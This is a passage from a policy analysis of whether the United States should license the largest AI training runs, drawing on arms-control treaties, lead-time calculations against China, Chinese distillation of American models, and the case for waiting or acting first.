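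An AI agreement could raise the same suspicion. If the threshold were 10^27 FLOP, Chinese companies might need foreign approval for training runs as large as those American companies had already completed. American officials would not want to give up their companies' lead before they could verify that China was complying.

The naval treaty shows that a weaker power will sometimes accept an unequal limit if it expects to fall further behind without one and gets something in return. China might want access to chips or American models. But the United States has less time to bargain than it did in 1946. The Soviet Union tested a bomb three years after Baruch's speech, while Finke puts Chinese models only about seven months behind American ones.

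### How closely AI resembles these cases

The table compares the four cases with an international agreement to license the largest training runs.

| Case | Number of actors | Visibility | Civilian value | Speed of change | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test threshold | Two states | Instruments abroad detect every large explosion | Low, and falling by the 1970s | Slow | Weapons laboratories and armed forces |
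| Warship limits | Five states | Ships are easy to see but hard to weigh | Almost none | Moderate; carriers overtook battleships in about 20 years | Navies and shipyards, while taxpayers save |
| Nuclear safeguards | About 190 states | Reactors are easy to see, small secret plants are not | High | Slow | Mainly states without nuclear weapons |
| Baruch Plan | Two main states | Poor; the Soviet programme was secret | High hopes for nuclear power | Fast | The leader loses its monopoly and the follower its chance to catch up |
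| AI training licence | Two main states and a handful of companies | Large clusters are easy to see, but not what they compute | Very high | Very fast | Companies, their investors and customers who wait for better models |

AI compares well on the number of actors and fairly well on visibility. Belfield writes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each item on the international list of controlled nuclear goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

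The other three features make AI harder to limit. Governments saved money when they stopped building battleships, but a company that stops a training run could lose billions in sales. These companies also have far more influence over their governments than shipyards had in 1922. And none of the successful limits covered a technology that changes as fast as AI.

Critics say the nuclear analogy is misleading. Hatz lists their reasons: AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, software is hard to detect, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check. Inspectors could find a way to tell an illegal Soviet missile from a legal one that looked identical from the outside, but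 nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI system will cause harm.

Supporters of compute limits can reply that inspectors would measure chips and training runs, which are physical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an argument by Baker that, with enough preparation, verifying an AI treaty would be no harder than the verification nuclear inspectors have already done. This answers the objection about detection but not the one about harm. A 300-kiloton explosion is more powerful than a 150-kiloton one whoever designed the bomb, but a larger training run does not always produce a more dangerous model. The test-ban treaty is therefore better evidence that two rivals could enforce a compute limit than that the limit would make them safer.

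Hatz defends the analogy on different grounds, arguing that nuclear history gives researchers a vocabulary for thinking about rivalry, warnings about what has failed, and evidence that governments once considered very ambitious plans. The warnings are the most useful to somebody designing a licence. Governments discussed the Baruch Plan seriously, but that does not make a similar plan more likely to succeed now.

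A few selected treaties can show that an agreement is possible and how it worked, but not how often such agreements succeed. A different selection would have given a different impression. No state has withdrawn from the Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, and Baker and colleagues call its violations notorious. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand inspections of suspicious sites, but none had taken place by 2021, which could mean that the threat of inspection deterred violations or that no member dared to demand one.

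A real success rate would require a list of every attempt, including those that failed before anyone signed, and an agreed definition of success. Even the Threshold Test Ban Treaty would be hard to classify. The United States and the Soviet Union appear to have complied with its limit, but they conducted about 500 tests in the 14 years before it entered into force and continued to develop new warheads.

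## What one country could gain or lose by licensing first

A government that cannot get a treaty can still license its own developers. The usual American objection is that China would then win the AI race. That depends on how far ahead American companies are, how much Chinese companies learn from them, and how much a licence would slow the leaders down.

### How long the American lead would last

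In 2025, Scher and colleagues guessed that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They cite Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models by test scores, but show no calculation.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that the United States led China by about four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It showed no calculation, but explained that catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and methods, and so would advance more slowly once the Americans stopped.

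A simple formula connects the two estimates:

time to catch up = lead ÷ Chinese speed

A speed of 1 means Chinese companies keep their present pace. With a six-month lead and a speed of 1, China catches up in six months, as Scher and colleagues guessed. If catching up takes a year instead, China's speed must have fallen to one half. So the two groups mostly agree about the lead and differ over how much China depends on American progress.

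A licence could slow American developers without stopping them. The table shows how long a six-month lead would last if it did. In the last column, China's pace falls by half as much as America's, so if American developers worked at 50% of their present speed, Chinese developers would work at 75%.

| American speed under a licence | Lead lasts, if China keeps its full speed | Lead lasts, if China partly depends on American progress |
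|---|---|---|
| 0% (a halt) | 6 months | 1 year |
| 50% | 1 year | 2 years |
| 75% | 2 years | 4 years |
| 90% | 5 years | 10 years |

These figures assume steady progress. If AI starts to speed up AI research, the first country where this happens could quickly get far ahead of the others, and the table would no longer apply.

### Measurements from late 2026

Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Estimates from late 2026 vary at least as much, mainly because they are based on different tests.

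*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a closed model first scored as well as the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot. This lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's parameters on 4 November. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days, only because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model.

Raschka used an index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. The gap looks much larger on the company's main index. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and came twelfth, while Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65. Kimi had ranked fourth until late October, when Artificial Analysis added harder engineering and research tasks and more unpublished questions. Qi thinks the new tests may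 expose a weakness that older ones missed.

Tests of hacking skill also show a substantial gap. In July, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Moonshot then improved quickly. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that K3.1 Pro did about as well at attacking three simulated networks as an Anthropic model from June. K3.1 Pro was released in October, so the lag was about four months.

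Some widely quoted figures give the gap between the best American and Chinese models as a percentage. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put it at 2.7%, and in October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, the lowest on record. Neither figure can be converted into months, because the last few points on a test may be the hardest to gain.

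The organisations that publish such figures may also have a stake in them. China Daily is a state newspaper. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the US government's testing centre may have a political agenda, because the centre reported a widening gap while Artificial Analysis found a fairly steady one.

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. A training licence would slow the development of models that companies have not yet released, and nobody outside the companies knows how large the American lead is in those models.

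### How much China learns from American companies

A measured gap also does not show what would happen after an American slowdown. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) propose dividing Chinese capability into two parts. One comes from China's own chips, researchers and data, and the other from the United States, through smuggled chips, espionage, returning staff, purchased training environments, work done with American models, and distillation. They think distillation deserves particular attention because it may matter a great deal and is relatively easy to reduce.

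On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from an American think tank, collects them:

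| Company | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributes to it |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |

Nobody outside Anthropic has verified these counts, but they are large enough to matter. If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens, Alibaba's would total about 29 billion, seven times what Epoch AI thinks is enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. Anthropic also reported that MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. A company that switches models this quickly would soon lose out if new American models stopped appearing.

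Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). A May commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), calls distillation a widely accepted industry practice and objects to American companies treating it as intellectual property theft. But the American complaint is mainly about how Chinese companies got the American models' answers. Anthropic says they used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts.

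It is harder to establish how much distillation has helped. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Qi attributes much of the progress to better algorithms and more efficient training. SCSP also recognises real Chinese engineering gains, but warns that test scores cannot distinguish them from the effects of distillation.

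The timing supports a mixed explanation. By SCSP's approximate figures, the American lead on Epoch AI's capability scale shrank from 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, then grew to nine by November 2025. The Alibaba campaign ran between April and June 2026, so it cannot explain the earlier catch-up, although unreported distillation might.

An American licence requirement for training would not give Chinese companies more chips. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, finds that US export controls have left China with a large and growing shortage of computing power, which its companies try to make up by smuggling chips and renting foreign hardware.

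If American companies stopped training but kept selling their existing models, Chinese companies could go on distilling them and might catch up in less than the year the AI Futures Project estimates. They would lose that help only as they drew level, and might then struggle to move ahead. The estimate is more plausible if American companies also block mass copying, keep their best models private and stop publishing their methods.

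Theft could quickly end a country's lead. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to keep out a determined foreign government, so if they race to build a very capable model, China might steal it soon afterwards. A government that slowed training while companies improved their security could therefore give its country a longer lead at the most dangerous stage.

### The modelled effect of limiting research compute

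The AI Futures Project has also modelled how progress would change if 70% of compute went to customers and 25% to safety research, as it proposes. It assumed that the remaining 5% would go towards making models more capable, and that the safety research would contribute as much to capability as another 5% of compute would.

In the model, the rule starts when companies reach "Automated Coder", the point at which they would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than stop using AI. The other inputs are the median estimates of two of the group's own forecasters.

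The group found that fixed shares gain most of their extra time while AI is still relatively weak. It considers this the wrong time, because later AI is more dangerous and could help more with safety research. Its alternative rule, which keeps new models out of AI research for nine months, allows faster progress at first and slows it more once AI is more capable.

How much a licensing rule slows AI progress depends on how progress scales with research compute. In one of the group's examples, AI takes 1.5 years at full speed to get from Automated Coder to outperforming top experts at almost everything. As a rough calculation, suppose a company had been using half its compute for research and the rule cut this to an effective 10%. If progress is proportional to research compute, it would be five times slower, and the same step would take 7.5 years. If progress is proportional to the square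 root of research compute, the step would take about 3.4 years.

The United States could not use all that time if China did not also slow down. By the method used in the table of lead times, a six-month American lead would last 8 to 15 months in the first case and 11 to 22 months in the second. The time a domestic slowdown could gain would depend more on the size of the American lead than on the strictness of the rule.

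The assumption about safety research is another weak point. If companies turned the whole 25% into better models, they would have three times as much effective research compute as the model assumes. Companies could also prepare training data in advance. No government has tried such a rule, so nobody can compare the model's results with experience.

The inputs are matters of judgement too. In August the group members' median dates for Automated Coder ranged from 2027 to 2030, and by December tilmanr and Schaeffer were citing new evidence that it might come sooner. The members also disagreed about their own proposal. Some thought an immediate, sharp slowdown would clearly be good, while others expected it to make little difference or help only slightly.

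### Testing models and delaying training

Many licences would reduce a country's lead far less than a halt would. In 2026, US officials held back new American models for several weeks, and The Washington Post's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* linked the delay to fear of hackers. The developers lost sales during the delay but could keep working on their next models.

The effect on the race of requiring a licence before training depends heavily on how fast the regulator works. If a developer trains a new generation of models every six months and has to wait a month for permission each time, it moves at six-sevenths of its former speed. A six-month lead over China would then last three and a half years, even if China did not slow down. If the regulator takes six months over each application, the developer moves at half speed and the lead lasts one year.

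A company that holds back a finished model loses sales immediately. A company that waits to train can use the chips it would have trained on to serve customers, so it may lose little revenue at first, but it will have a weaker product to sell later.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recommends something closer to a testing licence. Pacing here means giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, rather than halting training. Anthropic committed to the first step, giving evaluators ongoing access much like its employees have, and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. A company in a close race would probably not have made this commitment alone if it expected to fall far behind as a result.

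Amodei also thinks coordinated pacing could gain a year or two without the United States losing its lead. If that lead is six months, this would be difficult unless American developers kept most of their speed or China slowed down too.

### China's position

China already regulates the release of AI models more closely than the United States does. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company whose public AI service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. But the measures exempt research and development of services that are not offered to the public, so they do not require a licence to train a model. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, lists loss of human control among the risks of AI, but it is guidance, not binding law.

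China's priorities may differ from those of the American companies. Kyle Chan, an expert on Chinese technology policy, told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence but want to use AI throughout manufacturing, health care, research and government. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, similarly describes a Chinese strategy of open models and rapid deployment, unlike the American bet on enormous training runs.

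If this is right, China might not rush ahead while the United States slowed down. But some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. DeepSeek, for example, has long described general intelligence as its goal. The government could also change its mind if American caution gave it a chance to lead.

No Chinese official appears to have promised to match an American licence. The agenda that Yuyuan Tantian described before the November talks contained no limit on training. Beijing could adopt a threshold of 10^27 FLOP and give up little, because few if any Chinese training runs are that large. American negotiators who wanted real restraint in return would have to ask for something else, such as a lower threshold or tests for the most capable models.

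### The case for waiting

The best reason for the United States to wait is that it can use up its lead only once. If AI becomes most dangerous when it can automate research, a few months of caution at that point could be worth much more than the same months now. A government that slowed its companies early might have no lead left when it most needed one. The AI Futures Project accepts that slowing down early could have this effect.

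Waiting also avoids a large economic risk. Axios reported in July that roughly 40% of the US stock market depended on expectations about AI, and that a record one-third of American wealth was in shares. If investors took a licence as the start of a long halt, it could hurt many people who have nothing to do with AI companies. A licence that added a few weeks of testing would be much less likely to do that.

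Companies might also move their training abroad, though not quickly, because most of the largest clusters are in the United States. Congress could limit this by making the licence apply to American companies wherever they train. It would be harder to stop researchers and investors from leaving for foreign companies. The longer a strict licence lasted, the more time other countries would have to build clusters and attract those researchers and investors.

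### The case for acting first

Supporters of licensing first can question how much China would gain from taking the lead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which abilities China would lead in, how long the lead would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. However, advanced AI might itself speed up progress in many of those areas, which weakens this argument.

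Acting first would also teach officials how long assessments take, which tests companies can cheat on and what auditors need to see. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with trials of its proposed rules, including a requirement to spend 5–20% of compute on safety research. The country would give up little of its lead, and its government would be better prepared if it later needed to act quickly. If a government waits for agreement that AI has reached the dangerous stage, AI may already be past it.

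An American licence could also set a precedent. China might copy it because its leaders want safe AI too, or the two countries might use it as the starting point for an agreement. We have no good evidence of how likely either outcome is. The security benefits are less speculative because they do not depend on what China decides. A licence that required companies to protect their models from theft before training larger ones would defend the American lead, although it would also slow the growth of that lead.

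The decision would not be permanent either. The AI Futures Project points out that the United States could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it, but officials would have to know how close China was. If they planned to relax the licence once the lead fell to three months, they would already be at about that point in December 2026 by Raschka's measure. By Epoch AI's long-run average, the lead would still be four months longer than that.
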